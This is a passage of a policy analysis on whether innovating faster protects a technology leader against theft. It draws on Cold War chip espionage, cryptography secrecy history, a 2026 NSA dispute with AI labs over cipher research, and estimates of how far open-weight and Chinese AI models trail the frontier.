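Spying also seems to have displaced East Germany's own research. Industries that received more stolen information later applied for fewer patents. In the 2017 estimates, the typical difference in spying was associated with a drop in patenting of about half the East German average, while West German patenting didn't change. Patents are an imperfect measure of research, since a company that copies foreign technology has less to patent even if its engineers work just as hard. But the result fits the historian Kristie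 Macrakis's argument that East Germany put so much into stealing technology that its own innovation suffered. Glitz and Meyersson still found an overall gain from spying after allowing for this loss.

### Asian followers that caught up

Taiwan's TSMC is now the leading manufacturer of advanced chips, and it got much of its early know-how legally. Its founder, Morris Chang, had made his career at Texas Instruments, where Bucy also worked. With support from Taiwan's government, he built a company that made chips to other firms' designs and sold none of its own. According to Flamm, this depended on design tools that the US government had helped to develop. Chang was hardly copying, because he used his experience from the leader to do something new.

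TSMC later lost know-how to a rival. In 2015 Taiwan's Supreme Court upheld a ruling that Liang Mong-song, a former senior researcher at TSMC, had passed trade secrets to Samsung of South Korea, and barred him from working there until the end of that year. By then Samsung was making chips about as advanced as TSMC's. Samsung was already a very capable company, so it's unclear from the ruling how much the secrets contributed, but the case fits the East German finding that theft helps most when whoever steals is close behind.

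China's largest chipmaker, SMIC, gained less from copying and remained years behind TSMC. In 2009 a California jury found that SMIC had misused TSMC's trade secrets, and SMIC agreed to give TSMC $200 million and some of its own shares.

A case involving the American memory manufacturer Micron illustrates that chipmakers need equipment as well as know-how. The Taiwanese company UMC was developing memory chips for Fujian Jinhua, a new Chinese manufacturer. In 2018 the US government cut Jinhua off from American equipment, and without it the company could not go ahead with its plans for mass production. UMC pleaded guilty in the United States in 2020 to stealing a Micron trade secret and accepted a $60 million fine, but a US judge acquitted Jinhua in 2024.

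Faster innovation has also helped a leader recover. In the 1980s Japanese companies overtook American ones in memory chips. The United States responded with trade restrictions and subsidised a research consortium called SEMATECH. Flamm credits an industry-wide effort that included SEMATECH with cutting the time between generations of manufacturing equipment from three years to two. Chip innovation sped up after 1994, prices fell faster than ever, and the American share of the world market rose above Japan's again. Trade policy may have contributed, and American growth came mostly from chips other than memory. Still, this is good evidence that faster progress can defeat a strong commercial rival, although Japan's strength did not come from theft.

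### What theft does to the leader's own research

A leader can outpace a thief only if it can still afford the research. *Economic Espionage and Innovation Restrictions* (Kao and Tadepalli, 2025) examines 164 publicly known cases of attempted espionage against US companies, most often aimed at semiconductors, and compares the victims with other companies in the same industry. Within five years of a successful theft, the victims' revenue and research spending were both about 40 per cent lower than they would otherwise have been. Targets of failed attempts showed no such decline, although the difference in research spending between the two groups is inconclusive.

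Some of their other results support outpacing. The loss of revenue was greatest in industries that spend relatively little on research. Kao and Tadepalli think this is because technology in research-heavy industries soon goes out of date anyway. Chinese exports in the affected industries also made no net gain over ten years, as one would expect if stealing technology were much easier than using it. But export figures leave out chips that China uses at home, including in weapons.

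The fall in research spending is a problem for outpacing, because the victim slows down when it needs to speed up. Spending fell only in industries with many competitors, while victims in industries dominated by a few companies kept up their research, perhaps because they still had large profits to pay for it. The leading AI developers may be closer to the companies in these concentrated industries. All these results come from thefts that were detected and made public, and undetected thefts may have different effects.

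### Fighter jets and ordinary trade secrets

Gilli and Gilli (2019), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, argue that latecomers gain much less from a leader's weapons research than they once did, because weapons have grown more complex. Before the First World War, Germany built a battleship comparable to Britain's *Dreadnought*. A century later, China was struggling to match American stealth fighters, even though its spies had stolen many of the plans for the F-35. Many scholars of international relations have assumed that latecomers have an advantage because they can use the leader's research for free.

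The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019) names jet engines and aerospace software among the areas where China was behind. In a single-engine fighter, even a 0.1 per cent chance of engine failure is too high. Drawings can show the shape of an engine part, but making engines that reliable takes long experience with materials, manufacturing and testing. This is evidence about how long imitation takes, and China has kept working on its engines since 2019.

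Ordinary industrial secrets reach rivals much sooner. In a 1985 study of 100 American companies, the economist Edwin Mansfield found that rivals generally learned within 12 to 18 months that a company had decided to develop a product, and had detailed information about a new product or process within about a year.

In *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?*, a study of citations, companies typically took 3.3 years to build on one another's science and 4.8 years to build on one another's technology. Citations take time to appear in print, so these figures probably overstate the delay. But together with Mansfield's results, they suggest that finding out what a competitor has done often takes less time than building on it.

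### From chips to AI models

Someone who steals model weights avoids most of the difficulties that held back Soviet chipmakers. A copied chip design still has to be manufactured, and every chip made from it can be defective, whereas a copied model file is identical to the original and costs almost nothing to duplicate. The history of chips therefore gives little reason to expect a delay of years for someone who only wants to use a finished model.

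The Soviet experience applies most directly to the chips the thief needs to run the model, which are as hard to make as ever. But a shortage of chips protects the leader only until the thief can get enough of them.

A thief with only a model's weights has, in Bucy's terms, the product without the teaching that would help build the next model. Samsung's case suggests that hiring the developer's staff would supply some of that teaching. A capable model might also supply some, since it can answer questions about machine learning and help fix failed experiments, which a stolen chip could not do for Soviet engineers.

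East Germany's results suggest that the most capable rivals gain the most from each stolen idea. A Chinese laboratory a few months behind the frontier could apply a new training method at once, while a weaker one might not know how to use it. But the stronger laboratory might soon have found the method anyway. If it comes to depend on copying, its own research may also suffer, as East Germany's seems to have done.

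## How long secrets lasted in cryptography

Cryptography, the science of making and breaking codes, resembles AI's algorithmic insights more closely than chipmaking does. A new code can fit on a few pages, and any government with good mathematicians can use it, whereas a stolen chip design is of little use without a factory. The history of cryptography is also unusually well documented. Intelligence agencies and their contractors made several important discoveries in secret, academics later made the same ones independently, and the people involved eventually described what they had done. The time between the secret discoveries and the academic ones gives a rough measure of how long a secret can last without any known theft.

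### Public-key cryptography at GCHQ

In ordinary encryption, the sender and receiver share a secret key, so someone has to deliver it safely beforehand. If 1,000 people want to write to each other privately, they need 499,500 keys, one for each pair of people. In public-key cryptography, each person has a public key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message to them, and a private key that decrypts it. The 1,000 people need only 1,000 pairs of keys, and nobody has to deliver a secret key.

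In January 1970 James Ellis, who worked for the British intelligence agency GCHQ, showed that public-key encryption was possible in principle. Neither he nor the GCHQ mathematicians who looked at the problem after him could find a practical method. In November 1973 Clifford Cocks, a new recruit who had studied number theory, heard about the problem from a colleague and solved it in an evening. The following year Malcolm Williamson, also at GCHQ, found a way for two people to agree on a secret key over an open line.

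Small numbers are enough to show how Williamson's method works, though real systems use numbers with hundreds of digits. Suppose the numbers 2 and 11 are public. Alice secretly picks 3, works out 2³ = 8, divides by 11 and sends Bob the remainder, 8. Bob secretly picks 4, works out 2⁴ = 16 and sends her the remainder, 5. Alice then works out 5³ = 125 and Bob works out 8⁴ = 4,096, both of which leave a remainder of 4 when divided by 11. They now share the key 4, although neither sent it.

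Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published the same key exchange in November 1976, along with the general idea of public keys. In April 1977 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of MIT devised RSA, a slightly more general version of Cocks's system. GCHQ did not disclose its work publicly until December 1997, a few weeks after Ellis died.

GCHQ gained very little from this secrecy. There is no public record of it using the method before outsiders found it, and one obstacle was that the computers of the time were too slow. The secrecy delayed other governments, but in Cocks's case only by about three and a half years. GCHQ kept its work secret for another 20 years, though by then little except the history of the discovery was still secret.

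GCHQ also missed ideas that outsiders had. Diffie and Hellman proposed digital signatures, which let a recipient check who wrote a message, but the early GCHQ papers don't mention them. Williamson put off writing up his key exchange until August 1976, partly because he had come to doubt that such systems were secure. He had few colleagues who could help him check. Once RSA was public, mathematicians around the world tried to break it, and their failures gave users a reason to trust it.

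Secrecy probably slowed GCHQ's own research as well. GCHQ took nearly four years to answer Ellis's question, while the MIT team took less than five months after Diffie and Hellman asked much the same question in public. We would expect this difference from Kantrowitz's account of secret research, but it is a single comparison, and chance played a part. Still, Cocks solved the problem in an evening once he heard of it, and publishing it would have immediately made it available to every mathematician with his training.

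### Differential cryptanalysis

By 1974 IBM was designing the cipher that became the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the US government adopted for unclassified data. The designers had discovered differential cryptanalysis, a general method for finding weaknesses in ciphers, and made DES strong enough to resist it. The NSA knew the method too. IBM published the cipher but not the reasons for its design.

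Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published differential cryptanalysis, a method of attacking ciphers, around 1990. They found that DES resisted it surprisingly well, while several other ciphers did not. In 1994 Don Coppersmith, who had helped design DES at IBM, explained why the company had kept the method secret. After discussions with the NSA, IBM had concluded that publishing its design criteria would reveal the method, which worked against many ciphers, and would weaken the United States' advantage over other countries in cryptography.

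The NSA thus had about 16 years in which most foreign designers didn't know what to guard against. How much foreign traffic the NSA read as a result is still secret. DES users also benefited, because the cipher protected them from a method they didn't know about.

Everyone else went on designing ciphers without this knowledge. In 1987 the Japanese telephone company NTT published one called FEAL, which was weak against the method. Secrecy also led critics to suspect that the NSA had hidden a weakness in the unexplained parts of DES, though it had not. They were right that the DES key was too short. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a DES key in under three days.

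The experts working in secret also had gaps in their knowledge. In 1993 the Japanese cryptographer Mitsuru Matsui published another general method, linear cryptanalysis. DES had little special protection against it, so IBM's designers probably hadn't known of it. Academics had taken about 16 years to catch up with IBM on the previous method, but they moved ahead only three years later.

### Why some secrets last longer

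| Discovery | In secret | In public | Head start |
|---|---|---|---|
| The idea of public-key encryption | Ellis, January 1970 | Diffie and Hellman, November 1976 | 6 years 10 months |
| A practical system | Cocks, November 1973 | Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, April 1977 | 3 years 5 months |
| Key exchange | Williamson, 1974 | Diffie and Hellman, November 1976 | About 2 years |
| Differential cryptanalysis | IBM, by 1974 | Biham and Shamir, about 1990 | About 16 years |

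The first three head starts are close to the Seitz task force's guess of five years for tightly controlled information. The fourth is much longer, perhaps because few academics were studying ciphers of this kind in the 1970s. The table probably understates how long secrets last, because it can't include any that agencies still keep.

Newer work did not make any of these discoveries obsolete. RSA was nearly 50 years old in October 2026, when MIT News' *50 Years Of RSA* called attention to an article on preparing for its replacement. Designers still test new ciphers against differential cryptanalysis. A spy who copied Cocks's paper in 1973 would have obtained a method that stayed useful for half a century, whatever GCHQ invented afterwards. GCHQ lost its exclusive knowledge of the method because other people had the same idea.

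AI has far more researchers working on similar problems than cryptography had in the 1970s, so most AI secrets probably won't last as long. DeepSeek described its own approach to reasoning models within months of OpenAI's demonstration of one. An idea that researchers can test only with an enormous training run may stay secret longer, because few organisations can afford the run needed to discover it.

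### Kerckhoffs's principle

Cryptographers can design a system so that only its key has to stay secret, instead of guarding the whole system or replacing it faster than thieves can copy it. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy obtains the system, and that its key should be easy to change.

Thousands of soldiers may have to use a cipher machine, so the enemy will probably capture one sooner or later. Designing and issuing a new model takes years, but changing the key takes minutes. A modern key of 128 bits (ones and zeros) has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible values, and a computer that tried a billion billion per second would need about 11 trillion years to try them all. The army therefore needs to keep only the short key secret, and anyone may study the rest of the system and report its flaws.

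If AI had something like a cipher key, developers could stop worrying about most leaks. Weights resemble a key in that a model is useless without them, but they are enormous, and replacing them means training another model. More importantly, a new cipher key protects new messages from anyone who stole the old one, but stolen weights work just as well after the developer trains a new model.

If a developer encrypts its model's weights and guards the key, a thief who copies the stored file gets only scrambled data. But a computer has to decrypt the weights to run the model. Special chips can keep the decrypted weights inside protected hardware, which leaves fewer places to steal them from. Once a thief has an unencrypted copy, changing the key no longer helps.

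A customer's account for using a model over the internet is closer to a key, because the developer can close it. If the customer is distilling the model, doing so cuts off new answers, but the customer keeps those already collected. Algorithmic insights have no equivalent, because the thing worth stealing is the method itself, and Kerckhoffs advised assuming that the enemy already has the method.

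Andreessen's case for publishing code applies poorly to AI models. A cipher's owner loses little by publishing its design, because only the key has to stay secret. An AI developer that publishes everything has no similar small secret left to protect it.

### Attempts to restrain academic research

Academic cryptography alarmed the NSA as soon as it began to produce important results. In July 1977 an NSA employee, writing as a private individual, warned the engineers' association IEEE that publishing such work might break arms export laws. Hellman consulted Stanford's lawyers and went ahead with a talk that autumn, presenting his students' work himself because they had more to lose.

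In 1978, soon after Bobby Ray Inman became the NSA's director, the government issued secrecy orders on two inventions, one by George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee. The orders forbade the inventors to discuss their work. The government withdrew both orders within months, after public protests.

Inman then tried persuasion, arguing that some publications could harm national security. In 1981, a study group of academics and officials recommended that researchers voluntarily send the NSA their papers before publication. Davida, a member of the group, dissented. Some researchers sent their papers, but the NSA couldn't compel anyone to, and public cryptography kept growing.

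The restraints did little to slow academics because they applied to so few of them. The restraints might have had more effect in 1970, when hardly anyone outside government worked on cryptography. By 1977 the central ideas had been published, and a researcher in another country could ignore the NSA. Inman moved to the CIA, where in 1982 he and other officials called for tighter controls on scientific communication.

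### Export ciphers and the flaws they left

The United States also treated strong encryption as a weapon under its export laws. For much of the 1990s, American companies could generally sell encryption software abroad only if its keys were short, typically 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, few enough for a well-equipped agency to try them all. In 1995 a French student broke one this way in eight days with borrowed computers.

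American export rules on encryption probably helped the NSA read foreign messages for a few years, because most people use whatever encryption their software comes with. But the methods for making strong encryption were already public. A programmer abroad could write an encryption program from a textbook, without needing the kind of factories that give chip export rules something physical to control. In 1999 researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. American companies complained that they were losing sales to these foreign products, and in January 2000 the government dropped most of the restrictions.

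Software makers had built the weak ciphers into products so that American and foreign computers could communicate, and many never removed them after the policy ended. In March 2015 researchers announced FREAK, a flaw that could leave a connection with only export-grade protection even if both computers supported something better. About a third of secure websites, including the NSA's, still accepted the weak keys. In May another team announced a similar flaw, Logjam, which affected about 8 per cent of the million most popular websites.

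The restrictions were therefore still harming Americans 15 years after they ended. This supports the premise that protection can slow the protector more than the thief, but only when the protection weakens a product that everyone shares, as the export rules deliberately did. Guarding a laboratory's files doesn't weaken anything its customers use.

### Why recorded messages keep their value

Some stolen information stays valuable no matter how fast its owner innovates. In a project called Venona, American code-breakers worked from 1943 to 1980 on Soviet telegrams, most of them from the 1940s. The Soviet Union had mistakenly issued some single-use keys twice. Soviet spies learned of the project and Moscow improved its procedures, but it couldn't take back the telegrams the Americans had already recorded. In 1949, messages from five years earlier helped expose Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had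 passed on secrets of the atomic bomb.

Anyone who records encrypted messages today can keep them until they become readable. The main worry has been quantum computers, which use quantum mechanics to solve certain problems much faster than ordinary machines. Segal writes in *What the NSA's Post-Quantum Encryption Warning Really Means* that people have assumed computers able to break RSA and similar systems might arrive in five to ten years. NSA's *Post-Quantum Cryptography* defines the replacement for these systems as a family of algorithms designed to withstand quantum computers.

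A rule from the mathematician Michele Mosca shows when waiting is dangerous. Suppose messages must stay secret for x years, changing to a new cipher takes y years, and someone will be able to break the old one in z years. Then some messages will become readable too early if:

x + y > z

Suppose messages must stay secret for ten years (x), replacing the old cipher takes five (y), and an eavesdropper will be able to break it in eight (z). The last messages sent with the old cipher, in year 5, should stay secret until year 15, but the eavesdropper can read them from year 8, seven years too soon. If the change takes only one year, the last messages are exposed for three years. A message sent today is exposed for two years in either case, because a faster change protects future messages but not those an eavesdropper has already recorded.

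In an advisory of 2 December 2026, quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026), the NSA wrote that adversaries "are already collecting encrypted information" to decrypt later. It urged the operators of national security systems to change ciphers immediately. *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* (Sabin, 2026) explains that the agency also urged them to build in "cryptographic agility", the ability to swap algorithms quickly. Agility extends Kerckhoffs's advice from the key to the cipher itself. But some equipment can't change, and *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports the agency's warning that devices bought today may be impossible to secure later.

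A thief who stole an encrypted copy of an AI model today and could not decrypt it for eight years would then have an eight-year-old model. At the recent pace of the Epoch index, that model would be over 100 points behind the frontier, so innovating faster would have worked as a response to its theft. The thief might still find a use for training methods described in the company's stolen email, or for its customers' private conversations.

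### The 2026 dispute over AI and cryptography

The NSA issued its advisory partly because AI companies had privately told the government of new discoveries affecting ciphers in use. On 5 December OpenAI and Anthropic gave a little more detail in a joint statement on Anthropic's website (Anthropic, 2026). While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the mathematics that protects the internet. The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the US government's post-quantum standards.

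The statement did not announce a pause in research, but the New York Times had already reported that the NSA had asked both companies for one. *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story published by Geo News, cites two unnamed people who say that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all paused at the agency's request. VandeHei writes in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (2026) that it is unclear whether all three did. He also reports that intelligence officials feared China could steal the work and use it to break encryption.

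A pause goes further than secrecy, because a spy can't steal a discovery that nobody has made. It makes the most sense when defenders already know enough to act. The companies and the NSA agree that everyone should move to post-quantum ciphers, and a more detailed account of the old ciphers' weaknesses might help attackers more than it would speed up the move.

Innovating faster is a poor answer to the theft of a method for breaking an old cipher. Finding a better method doesn't make the stolen one useless, because the stolen one keeps working on new messages until people stop using the cipher. The defender has to replace the equipment that uses the cipher before the spy can exploit it, and discovering more weaknesses helps only if it makes that replacement faster or better.

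Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT cryptographer and Turing Award winner, thinks further research helps. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, supports careful disclosure, including time to fix systems before details become public, but opposes slowing the research itself. People come to trust ciphers that survive attempts to break them, and she doubts that mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but her argument fits the history of RSA and DES.

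The case for testing is especially strong for the new ciphers. In July 2026, Willison (2026) quoted an argument that AI was becoming good at testing ciphers at the best possible moment, because the world was still choosing replacements for the old ones. A flaw found now costs much less to fix than one found after every bank has installed the new system. On 30 November, Anthropic published results AI had discovered about the mathematics behind some post-quantum ciphers. Goldwasser judged that using them against today's systems would take astronomical resources, so this test mostly added to confidence in the ciphers.

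The companies take a position close to hers in their statement, citing her view that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. But both companies have restricted access to their findings, are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery, and are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks. They also plan to move their own systems to post-quantum ciphers in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

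How long secrecy helps depends on how soon others find the same weaknesses. Two companies made discoveries separately within a few months, which suggests that such discoveries won't stay exclusive for long, although it isn't clear from the statement whether the weaknesses were the same. One of Reuters' sources said the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months and cited estimates that Chinese models were only 90 days behind. The pause covered only cryptography, so those figures don't mean that Anthropic lost two-thirds of its overall lead. But if a Chinese laboratory could repeat the discoveries in 90 days, it might have them before OpenAI and Anthropic finished changing their own ciphers, and it would have them long before most of the world had changed theirs.

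The NSA is considering longer-lasting rules. According to Geo News, these could require government security clearances for sensitive cryptography work in the AI industry and give the agency a first look at significant code-breaking results. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the government was right to make such decisions about encryption. The security expert Christopher Soghoian said "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math" and expects the effort to fail because foreign companies would do the research anyway.

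The NSA has more power over this research than Inman had over academics, because only a few companies have the strongest models and those it reportedly approached are all American. Its rules would have the most effect while that remains true. They could also drive away people the companies need. One of Reuters' sources said some non-American cryptographers might lose access to their own work if the government classified it, and a foreign laboratory would be free to hire them.

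## How far imitators trail the leading AI models

The argument for outpacing is that a leaked advance soon loses its value because newer work replaces it. Cryptography has only a few old cases that test this, but several organisations now measure how long followers take to match the leading AI models. Their figures cover everything a follower does to catch up, including its own research, reading published papers and copying, so a short lag is not evidence of theft. It does mean that a leader can expect to have an ability to itself only briefly.

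### Open-weight and closed models

Open-weight models are the easiest followers to measure because anyone can download and test them. Epoch AI compared them with the best closed models on its Capabilities Index for every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. It took the best open-weight model available each day and found the last date on which the leading model of the time was not clearly better. On average, that date was four months earlier, and the open-weight models were 8 points behind.

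At 14 points a year, 8 points would be nearly seven months of progress, which is longer than the lag Epoch reports because Epoch allows for error in the scores. It estimated every score many times from random samples of the test results, and treated an open-weight model as level with an older leader if it came out ahead in at least 5 per cent of these estimates. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, for example, came out in April 2026 and scored 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier, scored 153.5, but the margins of error are wide enough that the two may be equal. When Epoch required the open-weight model to have the higher score, the lag rose to six months.

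The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, measured how far open-weight models trail closed ones at hacking in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber*. AISI gave models 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, with five attempts at each. The best open-weight model, GLM-5.2, which the Chinese developer Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. AISI also had models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model almost seven months older.

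AISI therefore put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. It considers the network attacks weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has only a few networks to test on. It also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter.

Later results are at the upper end of that range. Epoch AI's page *Open-weight models* puts the lag at six to seven months on Epoch's own index of hacking ability in October 2026, when the best open-weight model was Z.ai's GLM-5.3. A month earlier, Epoch had found a lag of about seven months on a visual reasoning test that used photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. Scores on that test had risen from 28 to 80 per cent in ten months, so seven months of progress at a steady rate would be about 36 percentage points.

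### American and Chinese models

Most of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so China's lag behind the United States is similar to that of open-weight models. According to Epoch AI, American developers have built every model that has topped its index since 2023. Chinese models trailed by four to 14 months, and by seven on average. Epoch calculated this before Moonshot released Kimi K3, its strongest model.

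In April 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro. CAISI (2026) used a method from school examinations, which estimates the ability of the pupils and the difficulty of the questions together. The chance that a model solves a task is:

probability = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

A model whose ability equals the difficulty of a task solves it half the time. CAISI scales its published scores so that every extra 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, which gives GPT-5.5 about 14 times the odds. On a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 per cent of the time. DeepSeek's model was roughly level with GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

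In July, CAISI reported a shorter lag for a newer Chinese model. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2's overall ability matched that of an American model from six months earlier, and its hacking ability matched that of one from four months earlier.

### Models that run on a home computer

Frontier models need data-centre equipment, but in August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card reached a given level of performance within a year of frontier models.

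That finding is more than a year old, but newer scores suggest a similar lag. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash, which has 35 billion weights and came out in February 2026, scored 144.9 on Epoch AI's index. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro led the index 11 months earlier with 144.6. Compressed to half a byte per weight, Qwen 3.5 Flash would take up about 17.5 gigabytes and fit on an expensive home graphics card, though compressing a model this much makes it somewhat less capable. Someone without a data centre may therefore have to wait only about a year for much of what the leading models can do today.

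| Followers | Measured by | Ability tested | Lag behind the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models | Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | Overall | 4 months, or 6 on a stricter rule |
| Open-weight models | UK AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Open-weight models | Epoch AI, September 2026 | Visual reasoning | About 7 months |
| Open-weight models | Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
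| Chinese models | Epoch AI, from 2023 | Overall | 7 months on average |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI, May 2026 | Overall | About 8 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, July 2026 | Overall | 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 months |
| Models for home computers | Epoch AI, August 2025 | Overall | 12 months or less |

### Why the estimates differ

Developers' own figures give the shortest lags. DeepSeek's results put V4 Pro about two months behind the leading American models, but CAISI found it was eight months behind. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between two Claude models, the older of which was only two months old, but CAISI found a lag of six months. Developers choose which results to publish and may tune their models to well-known tests.

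CAISI chose its tests before seeing any results, and it keeps some of them private. On a public test of fixing software, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 74 per cent and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 79. On a private test of rewriting programs in another programming language, they scored 44 and 60. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, similarly found that the gap between open and closed models is almost twice as large as public tests show. Doubling Epoch's four months would give eight, which is CAISI's figure for DeepSeek. But private tests may exaggerate the gap, because testers often run open models through outside companies whose versions can be worse than the originals.

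Some well-known estimates are percentages, which are easy to misread. Stanford University's AI Index for 2026 put the gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7 per cent, according to Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance* (2026). ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported that the financial research firm Bloomberg Intelligence found a gap of 6 per cent in June, down from an average of 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year. By October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, put it at around 3 per cent.

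A small percentage gap in scores can mean a lag of several months. On Epoch's index, a model with 158 points is only 3 per cent behind one with 163, but at 14 points a year those 5 points take more than four months to gain. Easy tests understate the lag even more. GLM-5.2 scored 98.6 per cent on one of CAISI's mathematics tests and beat Claude Opus 4.8, although CAISI judged GLM-5.2 to be about six months behind the frontier overall.

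A follower's lag also depends on when it is measured. The lag is shortest on the day the follower releases a model, then grows until its next release as the leaders advance. Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If each new model matched the frontier of three months earlier, Moonshot's lag would grow from three months to nine between releases and average six. Headlines tend to appear just after a launch, when the lag is shortest. Epoch's daily average for open-weight models avoids this problem.

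Most of these comparisons leave out models that the leaders haven't released to the public. In spring 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations. In CAISI's test of turning software flaws into working attacks, Mythos Preview reached 57 per cent of the goals, against 41 per cent for the best publicly available model and 21 per cent for China's GLM-5.2. GLM-5.2 therefore trailed the best public model by 20 percentage points and Mythos Preview by 36.

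High scores don't guarantee that people will use a model, either. In *Are Open Models Catching Up*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write that nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek's R1, the model that made the company famous in January 2025. They think GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks behind Anthropic's rapid revenue growth. Measured by such work, followers have caught up a good deal since early 2025, even if their scores haven't.

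Followers also compete on price. UK AISI estimated that GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 a task and Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 on hacking tasks that both models solved every time. A cheaper model that is half a year behind is still useful to many customers.

### The dispute over Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. It has 2.8 trillion weights, almost twice as many as DeepSeek's V4. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at building the visible parts of websites, in tests by the evaluator Arena. Moonshot published results for 35 tests, and K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of them and Fable 5 on 12, according to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier* (2026).

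Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, wrote a report titled "China has caught up in frontier AI". *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*, published by the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce, quotes him as saying that K3 had overturned the belief that China trailed the U.S. by six to eight months.

K3 did much worse than the best American models at hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports tests on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. The best American models gained the highest level of control over the target with 20 of the flaws on average, and K3 with none. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the best American models. K3 still beat GLM-5.2 on both tests, and it completed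 the whole network attack in one of ten attempts.

Most other estimates lie between three and six months. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* puts the gap at three to five months, down from a debated six to nine. Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, thinks the lag was at least four months and probably six, and expects K3 to do better on tests than in practical work. The index scores suggest a gap near the lower end, as K3 scored 158, about the same as GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had released 12 weeks earlier. Fedasiuk's conclusion fits some coding tests, but K3 had not caught up in every area.

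### How much of the catching up comes from copying

In a joint advisory in September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI alleged that six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai) had extracted billions of tokens from American models, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. The agencies called distillation the core of the companies' development strategy and said it greatly reduced the time and money needed to train a frontier model. They did not estimate how far behind the companies would be without distillation.

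The agencies were also careless about dates in the advisory. They list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September. The list also includes older models, so the error doesn't refute the main allegation, but it is a reason to be cautious about the details.

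The agencies also alleged that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Fable 5 to train K3. Moonshot released K3 only 37 days after Anthropic launched Fable 5. Pre-training a very large model takes weeks or months, so Fable 5's answers are unlikely to have shaped more than the last stages of K3's training, though those stages can greatly affect skills like coding. The agencies also list older American models as sources for Moonshot, and the company could have used those much earlier.

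The most detailed public numbers come from Anthropic. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, the web version of an October 2026 report by the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, collects them:

| Company | Exchanges with Claude, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|
| Alibaba | More than 28.8 million |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million |
| Moonshot | More than 3.4 million |
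| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 |

Nobody has independently verified these counts, and they cover different periods. They are also a poor measure of how much each company gained. Since 1,000 well-chosen examples can be enough to refine a model, DeepSeek may have learned a lot from 150,000 exchanges, while Alibaba may have discarded most of its 28.8 million.

SCSP acknowledges real Chinese engineering gains and warns that test scores can't separate them from gains due to distillation. Its reading of Epoch's index gives some reason to doubt that distillation is the main cause of China's progress. The gap between the best American and Chinese models fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1. The agencies date the distillation campaigns from "at least late 2024", so most of the narrowing came before the campaigns they describe. The gap then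 grew to about 9 points by November 2025, despite those campaigns. However, earlier campaigns may have gone unnoticed, and the gap might have grown further without distillation.

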